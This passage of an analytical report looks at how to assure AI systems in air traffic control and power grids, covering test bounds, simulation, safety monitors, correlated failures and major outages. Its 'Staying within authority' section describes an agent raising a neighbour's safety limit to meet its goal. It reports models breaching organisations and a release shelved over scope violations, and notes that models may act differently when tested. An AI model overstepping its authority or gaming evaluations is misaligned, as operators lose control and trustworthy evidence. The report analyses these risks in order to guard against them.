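Researchers have tested language models separately, mostly on the language controllers use. Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, transcribed the radio traffic from a light aircraft's tour of San Francisco Bay and asked nine models to write the controller's replies. A tenth model scored the replies from 1 to 5. The replies averaged about 4.1 for brevity and for handling callsigns, but only 2.1 for operational correctness, meaning whether the instruction was right.

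A human expert who re-marked 180 of the replies gave 3.8 for correctness, compared with the scoring model's 2.9, but still ranked correctness lowest. Ghazanfari and colleagues point out that this pattern is dangerous because listeners use fluency to judge how closely to check a reply. A reply that sounds professional may get less scrutiny than it needs.

The test was difficult because the models had no radar picture, traffic data or current weather. A human controller without these would also have to guess. But the grading was lenient, because the scoring model graded only the replies that most resembled the real controller's.

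The models also sometimes kept repeating their own mistakes. Under the most heavily scripted instructions, they tended to answer just "Roger", and each empty reply made the next one more likely. In one example, a model missed a required handover to another facility, but got it right when the researchers replaced its earlier replies with the real controller's. Tests of single decisions would miss this fault, so examiners need to run a language model through whole conversations and preferably whole shifts.

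Understanding instructions is also difficult for these models. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 messages between pilots and ground controllers at Singapore's Changi Airport, giving extra weight to the details that matter most for safety, such as the callsign and the runway. The best model scored 0.69 out of 1. The best result was 0.42 on a stricter score, which gives credit for a message only if the action and every critical detail are right. These scores came from clean written transcripts. When one of the smaller models worked from the output of one widely used speech recogniser instead, its weighted score fell from 0.45 to 0.07.

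*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) found that off-the-shelf models were inadequate for keeping small drones apart in simulations of crowded airspace, but that training them on the task reduced near-collisions. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) advises against using any of the models it tested in real air traffic control without further validation.

A current model with a radar feed might do far better than these results suggest. Developers have since released stronger models than those in the two radio tests, and neither team trained the models for the job. An operator who wants to rely on such a model should put it through the kind of examination that Hawk took.

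### How much a clean record proves

A perfect score in every competency would not show how often a system fails disastrously. The length of a test limits what it can show, and that limit is easy to calculate.

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of r failures per hour. The chance that it completes n hours without a failure is

e^(−rn)

where e is about 2.718. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. Statisticians usually rule out any rate so high that a clean record would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the one for which

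e^(−rn) = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives rn = 2.996, so r is about 3/n. After n hours without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n failures per hour.

Each Bluebird agent was tested for 1.5 hours. With no loss of separation in that time, the upper bound on the rate is 3 divided by 1.5, or two losses per hour. Nobody believes that Hawk's rate is that high, but a system that averaged two losses per hour would still have a 5 per cent chance of completing the test without one, so the test result alone cannot rule out that rate.

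Human trainees take the same exercises, and the same arithmetic applies to them. NATS can still rely on their results because the basic course is only the first stage of their training, and because NATS has long experience of how people who pass go on to perform. Hawk has no such track record, and a machine that passes may later fail in ways that no trainee has.

The bound becomes much more demanding for catastrophic failures. Under certification guidance for large airliners, a catastrophic failure of onboard equipment should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. That figure is a reasonable benchmark for air traffic control software, although it was not written for it, because a collision between airliners is a disaster of the same order. To support one in a billion by testing alone, a system would have to run for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure.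 A single failure during the test would increase the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

Running many copies at once has limited benefit. The London centre typically has five to 15 blocks of airspace open at a time. If an agent controlled 15 of them day and night for a year, it would accumulate 131,400 hours. If no failures occurred, that record would support an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 44,000 hours. It would also provide little evidence about correlated failure, in which many units fail at once because they share a component, model, supplier or input.

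The calculation also assumes that conditions in service, including the weather, match those in the test, and that the system stays the same. When Hawk's developers rewrote its rules, they created a system with no record. Some of the earlier evidence may still apply if a change is small, but the developer has to show why. A supplier that updates its model every month therefore loses part of its evidence each time.

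### Simulation, proof and independent monitors

No test can last 342,000 years, so engineers need other kinds of evidence, and the most obvious is simulation, which can run faster than real life. Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, report that Bluebird's twin can run up to 200 times faster. One copy would still need about 1,700 years to complete three billion hours, but 1,700 copies could do it in about a year, which would be expensive but not unrealistic.

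The resulting bound would apply only to the simulator. It would carry over to real airspace if the simulator produced the same dangerous situations about as often as they occur in reality. Bluebird's twin varies aircraft speeds, climb rates and pilot delays using historical data, but Pepper and colleagues leave rare events such as radio failures and airspace incursions to future work, so even three billion simulated hours without these events would not test how an agent handles them.

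The twin is accurate in more ordinary conditions. When Carvell and colleagues replayed trainees' instructions through it, the average sideways error in the three test exercises was about a quarter of a nautical mile or less. In the least accurate exercise, about 8 per cent of aircraft exceeded the team's error limits, and researchers checked these by hand. Keane and colleagues are developing a structured, evidence-based argument that the twin is accurate enough for its intended uses, but do not yet claim to have established this.

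Even a very accurate simulator contains only the hazards that somebody thought to include. Someone designing a test for the Zurich control room probably would not have combined a disabled visual alert, a faulty backup telephone line and a delayed Airbus on another frequency. Simulation is better at finding failures than at proving that none remain, because a clean run may only mean that the simulator left out the hazard.

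Formal verification proves mathematically that a program obeys a stated rule for every input within stated bounds, including inputs nobody has tried. It avoids the 3/n problem because it does not depend on counting hours. Mallard's route design is a simple example of the reasoning. The left and right lanes of a route are seven nautical miles apart. If each aircraft stays within one nautical mile of the centre of its lane, any two aircraft in different lanes are at least five nautical miles apart, which is the minimum separation.

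The conclusion holds only if aircraft navigate with the necessary accuracy. The navigation standard for these routes, RNAV1, requires an aircraft to stay within one nautical mile of its intended path for at least 95 per cent of its flying time. Kent and colleagues say that the standard guarantees this accuracy, but the proof does not cover the remaining time, up to 5 per cent of the total.

Engineers can also prove that a program follows an inadequate rule. A program could provably maintain separation at every moment and still fail the Bluebird test because the rule didn't cover radio failure. Pepper and colleagues argue that neither formal proof nor automated testing can capture the judgement of trained controllers, so they want human examiners as well. Engineers can prove useful rules about programs as small as a signal monitor, but large language models are far too big for the methods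 in ordinary use.

With an independent safety monitor, engineers don't have to prove anything about the complicated system. This small, separate program checks each instruction before it takes effect and blocks any that breaks a fixed rule, much as the device in a roadside cabinet checks for conflicting green lights. A monitor for Hawk could block any instruction that would not keep the aircraft apart for the next 15 minutes if there were no further contact. Because the monitor is small, engineers can test it thoroughly and perhaps verify it.

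A monitor can make testing far more manageable. If it misses no more than one dangerous instruction in 1,000, disasters stay within one in a billion hours as long as the agent issues no more than one dangerous instruction in a million hours. Demonstrating that rate takes three million hours without a dangerous instruction, which 20 copies of Bluebird's simulator could complete in about a month. By the same reasoning, the monitor would need to catch about 3,000 dangerous instructions in a row to demonstrate its miss rate. Each bound would hold with 95 per cent confidence, and both together with at least 90 per cent.

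This calculation multiplies the two failure rates, which is valid only if the monitor is no more likely than usual to fail when the agent does. If both rely on the same faulty radar, the agent may give a dangerous instruction and the monitor may approve it. The technical work in Zurich similarly removed two protections at once. The monitor should therefore have its own source of data, and preferably different designers.

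A monitor also needs a safe fallback for when it blocks an instruction. A traffic signal cabinet can switch the lights to flashing, but aircraft keep moving, so blocking an instruction may leave them on the collision course the agent was trying to correct.

The most convincing evidence for a narrow controller would combine these methods: simulation to find faults, proof that the controller follows the few rules engineers can state exactly, and a monitor to catch faults the other two miss. Regulators usually ask for such evidence in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

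### Staying within authority

A highly competent system that almost never makes a mistake can still do things that nobody authorised. Tests of competence measure how well it achieves a goal, not whether it uses only the means it is allowed to use. Training that rewards only success makes a system better at finding ways to succeed but doesn't teach it to avoid the forbidden ones.

An AI agent might be asked to reduce delays in one region. A weak agent reshuffles the departure times. A stronger agent that can also log in to a neighbouring region's planning system notices that the queue would clear if the neighbour's capacity figure were higher, and raises it. Delays fall, so the stronger agent scores better on its task, but it has changed a limit that another manager set for safety. The weak agent stayed within its authority partly because it never found this option.

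Greater capability can also help a system stay within its assigned authority. A more capable model may better understand what an instruction is meant to exclude and recognise when to ask. However, a test of competence does not establish whether it will then comply.

Events in 2026 show that the concern is practical. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is a useful precedent for infrastructure because OpenAI tested staying within limits as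 a separate property and stopped a release over the result.

These events have little direct bearing on a narrow controller such as Hawk. Bluebird's simulator accepts 11 types of instruction, which cover an aircraft's route, heading, height, speed and radio frequency. Hawk can choose a bad heading, but it has no instruction for entering another computer. An inspector can largely confirm that Hawk stays within its authority by checking which instructions the interface accepts. The breaches also took place during cybersecurity tests, so they do not show how often a general-purpose agent would overstep while timing traffic signals.

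They matter much more if an operator gives a general-purpose agent broad access to a control room. Testing can help, but the 3/n rule applies here too. An agent that completes 3,000 test tasks without overstepping may still overstep as often as once in 1,000 tasks, or ten times a day if it handles 10,000 tasks daily. Test results are also a less reliable guide to behaviour in service, because a capable model may recognise a test and act differently.

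The operator should therefore first check what the agent can access, and use behavioural tests as secondary evidence. The one-way data link planned for Bluebird's shadow trial is a good model, since it would prevent an agent from affecting real aircraft however it behaved. Narrow controllers need the same protection from the tools around them. If a general-purpose agent maintains Hawk's software and can rewrite its rules, it can indirectly give any instruction that Hawk can give, and an inspector who examines only Hawk will miss this risk.

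## Scale: when one fault reaches everyone at once

If one general-purpose agent maintains the software of every control centre, a bad change can disrupt air traffic across the whole country, rather than only in the part of the airspace that one centre controls. Scale adds to risk through exposure, correlated failure and interaction, and each needs its own precautions.

The simplest effect of scale is greater exposure. If a signal-timing system causes one injury per ten million journeys, a city with ten times as many journeys should expect ten times as many injuries. The danger to each traveller stays the same. It may even fall, because a large operator can spread the cost of testing over more users.

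Correlated failures may be no more frequent on average, but when they all happen on the same day, no neighbouring system is still working to take over.

Interactions between units can cause harm even when every unit works as designed. Two control centres might both reroute flights around a storm through a third centre's airspace. Each decision makes sense given the information that centre has, but together they send the third centre more aircraft than it can handle.

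### A model with 20 control centres

Suppose a country has 20 control centres, and each is out of service on 1 per cent of days. If the failures are independent, an outage at one centre makes an outage at another neither more nor less likely. The expected number of centres out on a given day is

20 × 0.01 = 0.2

If 20 systems are each out on 1% of days, independently of one another, the chance that all 20 are out on a given day is 0.01^20, or one in 10^40. The universe is only about 5 × 10^12 days old, so a total outage is practically impossible.

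Now suppose that a tenth of each centre's failures come from one component that all 20 share, such as a data network or a forecasting model. This component fails on 0.1 per cent of days and takes every centre down with it. On the other days, each centre has a 0.9 per cent chance of failing for reasons of its own. The expected number out becomes

0.001 × 20 + 0.999 × (20 × 0.009) ≈ 0.1998

which is almost the same as before. But all 20 centres now fail together about once in 1,000 days, or once every two years and nine months.

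When one centre is out, its neighbours can take some of its traffic, but not if they are out too. Each additional outage therefore does more harm than the last. As a simplification, the model sets the harm equal to the square of the number of centres out, so one outage does 1 unit of harm, two do 4 and 20 do 400.

Let N be the number of centres out. With independent failures, the expected cost is the variance of N plus the square of its average:

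E(N²) = 20 × 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.2² ≈ 0.24

With the shared component, it is

E(N²) = 0.001 × 400 + 0.999 × (20 × 0.009 × 0.991 + 0.18²) ≈ 0.61

| | Independent failures | A tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of centres out | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Days with no centre out | 81.8% | 83.4% |
| Days with all 20 out | 1 in 10^40 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected daily cost | 0.24 units | 0.61 units |

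About two-thirds of the cost in the second column comes from one day in 1,000. The other days look slightly better than before, because more of them pass without an outage. An operator who studies a year of records has a 69 per cent chance of finding no total outage, and could then easily conclude that the centres fail independently.

The size of the increase depends on how steeply the cost rises with the number of centres out. If the cost is proportional to that number, the shared component makes almost no difference to the expected cost. If the cost rises with the number to the power of 1.5 instead of its square, the shared component raises the expected cost from about 0.22 to 0.28 units.

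### Shared models and shared mistakes

When several centres run copies of the same AI model, copies that receive the same input will usually make the same mistake. Human controllers share training and manuals, so their mistakes aren't fully independent either, but the controllers at 20 centres are unlikely to misjudge the same storm in the same way. An update can also introduce a new fault into every copy overnight.

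Centres that use different models may still depend on the same data centre, weather feed or supplier. *The use of AI for improving energy security*, a study by the American research organisation RAND, lists dependence on suppliers among the possible risks of AI in power grids.

The FAA is extending SMART to every high-altitude centre, so if it makes a bad forecast, traffic managers at several centres may act on the same mistake. A fault in the planned common automation platform could be more dangerous, because controllers would use it to keep aircraft apart.

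Buying from several suppliers may not prevent shared faults, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar errors, but so did the larger and more accurate models from different companies.

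*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It also found that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. This weakens the case for having one language model check another's instructions, since the checker may approve mistakes it would have made itself.

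Both studies tested models on general language tasks, so their figures do not apply to a control room, and developers have since released stronger models. Because more accurate models make fewer mistakes, they can fail together less often even when a larger share of their failures coincide. For example, two weak models that each fail in 10 per cent of cases, with half of those failures coinciding, fail together in 5 per cent of cases. If two strong models each fail in 1 per cent of cases and 80 per cent of those failures coincide, they fail together in only 0.8 per cent.

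The strong pair is clearly better, but an engineer who assumed the two models fail independently would have expected them to fail together in 0.01 per cent of cases, underestimating the risk by a factor of 80. An operator who relies on two models should therefore measure how often they fail on the same cases. A fixed-rule monitor, like the one that could check Hawk's instructions, is more likely than a second language model to fail independently of the first.

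### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

A fault in a shared network stopped departures across the United States in November 2026. No AI was involved, but the outage shows how a small local change can spread.

The FAA's telecommunications network carries radio and radar data between control centres and remote sites. L3Harris, the contractor that runs it, has been replacing copper lines with fibre and installing new routers. On 21 October one of its technicians tried to install a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, but failed and suspended the work.

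The technician returned on 13 November. According to Bedford's testimony, reported in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, he did not know about a fault in the fibre line that kept the router from configuring itself properly. He forced the installation through, which set off a cascade on a backup copper line and flooded the network with signals.

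MeriTalk reports that the network began receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and its older equipment became unstable. From about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, the instability affected 17 of the 22 high-altitude centres and several facilities that handle traffic near airports. The FAA stopped departures nationwide.

To stabilise the network, L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where technicians had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. The FAA disabled a broadcasting function on the routers at fault and, as a precaution, on about 60 similar ones. Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m., after nearly five hours.

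About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working throughout, and controllers and pilots brought the flights down safely, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. At least 827 flights diverted, and 670 of them returned to the airport they had left, according to Associated Press figures in Business Standard.

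The explanations differ in detail. KSL's *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says* reports that L3Harris found an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent change from copper to fibre. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that Duffy put some of the blame on the contractor and told senators that a wrongly configured router had created "a loop of data" and that the network was inadequately monitored. Bedford described the FAA's own analysis as preliminary. In all three accounts, work at a remote site overloaded a network on which most of the country's centres depended.

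On the first evening, the homeland security secretary said investigators had no evidence of a rogue AI system but had not ruled one out, according to Financial Express' *US FAA ground stop*. Duffy soon said the FAA's AI tool was not to blame, and SMART's developer denied any connection. The later findings about the routers support both statements.

Technicians had done the same kind of maintenance thousands of times without such trouble, according to Duffy, but that record was little protection against an unusual combination of a faulty line, a new router and old equipment. L3Harris expects to convert more than 3,600 routers under the replacement programme, but had told lawmakers that it had installed 400 and that only 69 were operating. Less than 2 per cent of the planned routers were therefore in service when the fault disrupted more than three-quarters of the centres.

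### How many flights the outage cancelled

Published counts of cancellations range from 5,000 to nearly 20,000, mainly because they cover different periods and operators. The lowest, in Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026), covers only flights canceled by 8 p.m. on the first evening. For the whole day, the FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations, including 9,082 by major airlines. FlightAware, a flight-tracking service, counted 9,132, so its figure probably leaves out many flights by smaller operators.

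FlightAware counted about 6,600 more on Saturday, and The Straits Times' *US flight cancellations top 17,000 in worst tech-related outage* puts FlightAware's Sunday count at just over 2,200. The three days add up to about 18,000. The total of close to 20,000 in Mint's *The mounting toll of the nationwide ground stop* also includes Monday morning.

The outage probably accounts for roughly 8,000 of the airline cancellations on its first day, 13 November. Cirium, an aviation data company, counted more than 9,000 cancellations that day, about a third of scheduled trips, which implies a schedule of around 27,000. Airlines had previously been cancelling an average of 3.4 per cent of departures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What to know about flights after the U.S. nationwide ground stop* (2026), so they would normally have cancelled about 900 of those trips.

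An earlier regional outage is a rough test of the model's squared cost. In September 2025, cuts to two fibre cables disrupted the main and secondary data paths to the facility that handles air traffic around Dallas. The resulting ground stop lasted about five hours, and American Airlines cancelled more than 530 flights that day, according to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*.

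The national outage affected at least 17 times as many facilities as the Dallas one and led to about 17 times as many cancellations, which suggests that harm grows in proportion to the number of facilities affected rather than to its square. The comparison is crude because the Dallas figure covers only one airline at a major hub. Cancellations also leave out part of the harm, since a passenger stranded in Dallas could have driven to another city and flown from there, but during a national stop the next airport was closed to departures too.

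### Backups and updates that carry the same fault

A backup provides little protection against a fault that also disables it. Britain's automatic flight-planning system failed this way on 28 August 2023. A plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris contained two navigation points with the same name, about 4,000 nautical miles apart. The software could not identify the British part of the route, so the main system and its backup both shut down to avoid sending wrong data to controllers.

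The backup then took over, but it ran the same software and shut down too when it received the same plan. According to NATS's report on the incident, both had shut down within 20 seconds, although the system had processed more than 15 million plans over the previous five years. Staff had to enter plans by hand, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

The 20-centre model shows how much protection a shared fault removes. If a system and its backup each fail on 1 per cent of days, independently, both are out once every 10,000 days. If a tenth of their failures are shared, both are out about once every 925 days. Even a backup that runs different software may copy bad data from the main system. In January 2023, a damaged file disabled the American system that sends safety notices to pilots and also corrupted its backup, according to people familiar with the review cited in Moneycontrol's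 *FAA links computer outage to procedural error*.

A faulty update can make unconnected machines fail together. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent one to customers' Windows computers. CrowdStrike's software tried to read a 21st item of data where only 20 existed, and the computers crashed. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million machines. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but airlines, hospitals and banks relied on many of them.

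An event that affects many systems at once can also overload the people who are supposed to help. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 homes and businesses and knocked out many traffic signals. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said its taxis crossed more than 7,000 such signals that day. But the cars sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that replies were slow, and some cars stood in the road and added to the congestion.

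The cars had no mechanical fault, and remote staff could have handled a few requests at a time. An operator that relies on people to help an AI system when it is uncertain must therefore plan its staffing for times when every unit is uncertain at once, rather than for the average number of requests.

### When operators with AI disturb the grid

Power companies make their own decisions, but each decision changes the conditions the others face. In the RAND working paper *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) simulated what might happen to a grid as more of its operators adopted AI.

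The simulated grid has two kinds of operator. Generators pay to produce power, and load aggregators earn money by supplying it to consumers. Each operator tries to maximise its own payoff, but all pay a heavy penalty if production and consumption don't match. At each step, the program chooses one operator at random to adjust its production or consumption, unless a network fault has cut that operator off.

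The operator usually picks an option with a high payoff, but sometimes it picks a poor one. Its probability of choosing option a is

P(a) = e^(T × u(a)) / the sum of e^(T × u) over all available options

where u(a) is the payoff from that option, and a higher T makes the operator more likely to choose the best one.

Tapia and colleagues modeled AI mainly as giving operators a wider choice. Operators with AI could consider every option, while the others could consider only options close to their current one. The researchers ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps at each level of adoption, from one to twelve AI-equipped operators of each kind.

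With very few AI-equipped operators, the grid slowly approached its best total payoff. With more, it improved faster, but a growing number of runs then fell into a much worse state that was hard to leave. A bad choice by an AI-equipped operator could change output so much that the next operator often could not compensate. Operators without AI could make only small changes, so others could easily correct their mistakes. They acted as a buffer, and the grid became less stable as their share shrank.

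In this model, strictly limiting the size of each decision by restricting AI-equipped operators to nearby options prevented these falls, but it also gave up much of the benefit of AI. On a scale where the best possible total is close to zero, the limited version settled at about −970,000. Runs with only a few AI-equipped operators and no such limit averaged about −15,000, while the bad state was around −4.5 million.

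The danger in the simulation comes from many operators being able to make large, mistaken changes, whether or not they use AI. Tapia and colleagues also saw falls into the bad state in their version of the original model, where every operator had the full range of options and none had AI. When they modelled AI that made faster decisions, had more reliable communications or was more likely to choose the best option, none of these abilities produced the same decline. However, they tested each ability separately, so they did not examine an operator with both a wide range of options and better judgement, which is presumably what a company buying AI would want.

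The paper does not give a usable safe limit for adoption either. It describes six AI-equipped operators of each kind as fairly stable in one passage and as already unstable in another. The model also leaves out overloaded lines and cascading failures, and the working paper has not been formally peer reviewed. It is useful mainly as a warning that a successful trial with one or two operators may not predict what happens when most operators adopt the same technology.

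### When central control is worth the risk

The same simulation provides an argument for central control. Tapia and colleagues suggest that an authority able to coordinate several operators might bring the grid back from its bad state. Economists use the term "price of anarchy" for the gap between what self-interested operators achieve separately and the best they could achieve together. A central controller can reduce this gap because it has a view of the combined effect of decisions that look sensible one at a time. In air traffic, for example, a national planner can notice that two centres are about to send their flights into the same airspace.

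A central system can also remove local errors. It can detect a faulty radar by comparing one centre's data with its neighbours', and engineers can correct a software mistake once for everyone. Refusing AI also means giving up benefits. In a separate RAND study, researchers modelled a bitterly cold week in Europe. According to RAND's summary, AI control of heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves in the simulation and cut average costs by about 10 per cent.

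This argument is convincing if the central system is reliable enough, and the 20-centre model gives a rough threshold. Suppose the system halves each centre's own failures, from 1 per cent of days to 0.5 per cent, but takes down all 20 centres whenever it fails. If harm rises with the square of the number of centres down, the system is an improvement only if it fails less than once in about 3,100 days, or eight and a half years. If it eliminated local failures, it could fail up to once in about 1,700 days, or four and a half years. American air traffic control had nationwide stops in January 2023 and November 2026, less than four years apart. Different systems failed each time, so the two stops do not give a failure rate for either system, but they suggest that the standard is hard to meet.

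Isolating regions from one another reduces the expected loss from faults in a shared component. If the 20 centres are divided into four regions of five, each with its own copy of the component, and each copy still fails once in 1,000 days but independently of the others, the expected loss falls from 0.61 units to 0.32. That removes about four-fifths of the increase caused by sharing. The regions can still exchange forecasts and flight plans, as long as each can cut the connection and continue alone. Each should also limit how many messages it accepts from the others, so that a flood of messages from one region cannot overwhelm the rest.

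The copies are not independent if they all receive the same bad update on the same day. With staged updates, an operator installs a change in one region, waits, and then extends it to the others. Staging would probably have limited the CrowdStrike failure to a small group of machines, because the fault appeared almost at once. But when an update fixes a security flaw, staging leaves the waiting regions open to attack.

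Staged updates are less useful against a fault that needs a rare trigger. The British flight-planning software worked for five years before it received the flight plan that triggered its fault, and no reasonable waiting period would have been that long. Staging also fails when the first units changed can disturb all the others, as the new American routers did. Operators therefore need to isolate the regions from one another before they can rely on staged updates.

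Using different models in different regions can protect against rare triggers if tests show that the models fail on different cases. But each model needs its own safety case and staff who understand it, and two models may work badly together at a border. For example, one might hand over aircraft at heights the other does not expect. Diversity is therefore most valuable in monitors and backups, which are useful only if they keep working when the main system fails. Neighbouring regions that hand over aircraft every few minutes may do better with the same well-tested model, with each region running its own copy and updating it on a different day.

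## Necessity: dependence, fallback and the ability to switch off

The harm from an outage depends on both the scale and the necessity of the service. Scale is the number of people it serves. Necessity is how much harm follows when the service is absent, and how long it takes to provide a substitute. Electricity has both, but a service can have one without the other. A video service with 200 million subscribers has scale but isn't a necessity, since its subscribers can find something else to do for an evening. A hospital's oxygen supply may reach only 40 patients, but it is a necessity because some of them could die within minutes of losing it.

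### Estimating the loss

A first estimate of the expected loss per year multiplies four quantities:

failures per year × people served × harm per person-hour × hours until a substitute works

The failure rate reflects reliability and the number of people reflects scale. The other two quantities together reflect necessity.

Suppose a system serves a million people, fails once in ten years, and costs each person $2 for every hour without it. If a substitute takes five days (120 hours) to arrive, the expected loss is

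0.1 × 1,000,000 × $2 × 120 = $24 million a year

If staff can restore the service in five hours, the expected loss falls 24-fold to $1 million a year, although the system fails just as often as before. Engineers could achieve the same reduction by making the system fail only once in 240 years. But by the 3/n rule they would need about 720 years without a failure to demonstrate that reliability, whereas an operator can rehearse a five-hour restoration in a day.

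A fallback is valuable because it provides the people, equipment and procedures to run a function when the automated system is unavailable.

The estimate counts every hour of an outage as equally harmful, but later hours usually do more damage because people run out of reserves. *Blackout in Spain* (Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from the power cut of April 2025. The batteries in portable oxygen machines for patients at home last two to eight hours. Mobile phone masts worked only as long as their batteries or generators did. Most petrol stations could not pump fuel without electricity, so ambulance crews had to monitor their fuel levels.

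Suppose an outage costs each person $2 an hour for the first eight hours and $20 an hour after that. Five hours would cost $10 per person and five days would cost $2,256, about 226 times as much, so the 24-fold figure is far too low in this case.

Other harm happens all at once, as when a power cut traps people in lifts. If most of the harm is like this, restoring service quickly prevents less of it. The disruption can also outlast the fault. Homeland Security News Wire's *When the Skies Stop* (2026) reports that the ground stop of November 2026 left aircraft and crews in the wrong places, and that recovery could take days. The estimate should therefore count the hours until people have a working service again, which may be long after engineers have repaired the equipment.

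### Safe states

Some systems can stop without doing much damage. A safe state is a condition that operators can put a system into when something fails, without causing serious harm. The three main examples differ greatly in how safely they can stop.

| | Nearest thing to a safe state | What must still work | Harm while it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic | Halt departures and land the aircraft already flying | Enough controllers, radios and radar to bring them down | Stranded passengers, late freight |
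| Road signals | Flash red, so that drivers stop and take turns | Electricity at the junction | Queues, slower ambulances |
| Power grid | Disconnect some customers to save the rest | Equipment that acts within seconds | The disconnected customers lose power at once |

Air traffic control has a good safe state, with all aircraft on the ground, but reaching it takes time. During the ground stop, controllers still had to keep aircraft already in the air apart until they landed. If an AI system normally handled twice as many aircraft as controllers could, there might be no safe way to switch it off at a busy hour. Operators can therefore lose a safe state as traffic grows, even if the equipment and the rules stay the same.

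Traffic signals can fall back to flashing red only if they have power. A power grid has no such fallback, because the people who depend on it suffer as soon as it stops. Disconnecting everyone may protect the generators and lines from damage, but it endangers patients on ventilators.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 that afternoon, a total blackout hit mainland Spain and Portugal, affecting more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes a combination of causes centred on voltage.

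Generators disconnect themselves when the voltage gets too high, to avoid damage. Many also hold the voltage down while running by absorbing reactive power, which moves back and forth in the grid without doing useful work. When one of these generators disconnects, the voltage rises further and may push the next one over its limit. Spain had little room for error because its rules allowed the main grid to reach 435 kilovolts but required some generators to stay connected only up to that level, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

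| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power swings across the grid in two episodes. Operators calm it by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raises the voltage |
| 12:32:00 | The voltage begins to climb at many points |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 megawatts |
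| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts begin to disconnect across several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

Only 27 seconds passed between the Granada disconnection and the loss of the last link. Spain had large coils, called shunt reactors, that could have lowered the voltage, but operators switched them by hand. About 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and the operators had no time to connect the rest. The automatic schemes that disconnect customers worked as designed, but they were meant mainly for a shortage of generation and could not stop a cascade that began with high voltage.

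The panel's recommendation to control the reactors automatically is strong evidence against relying on people for the fastest functions. But it does not support using AI, because the panel considered its solutions feasible with existing technology.

Restoring power took much longer. Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start, so engineers begin with the few that can start without it (a "black start") or with power from a neighbouring country. They then build small areas of working grid, called islands, and join them once they are stable, according to NESO, Britain's grid operator. The first Spanish substation had power from France by 12:43, according to Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator. But attempts to restart from local power stations failed in at least six areas, and engineers had to bring in power from neighbouring zones. Spain's grid was meeting half of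 demand by 22:00 and almost all of it by 07:00 the next day. Portugal's grid was fully restored shortly after midnight.

Voice links failed at some power stations and local distribution companies, and The Star's *Spain identifies systemic weaknesses behind 2025 blackout, urging grid reform* (2026) reports that disrupted telecommunications hampered the restoration. Engineers need telephone networks, which run on electricity, to restore power, so an operator who plans the fallbacks for power and telephones separately may find that neither works.

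Spain and Portugal could at least import power from France and Morocco. If a single faulty control system had shut down all of Europe's grids, France would have had no power to send.

#### Deaths and other harm

All trains and metros stopped, and most flights were cancelled, according to PISM's *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe*. Traffic signals went dark, leading to many minor accidents and delaying ambulances. Authorities confirmed eight deaths. Fires and fumes from substitute sources of light, heat or power caused four of them, and at least one person died after a home ventilator failed.

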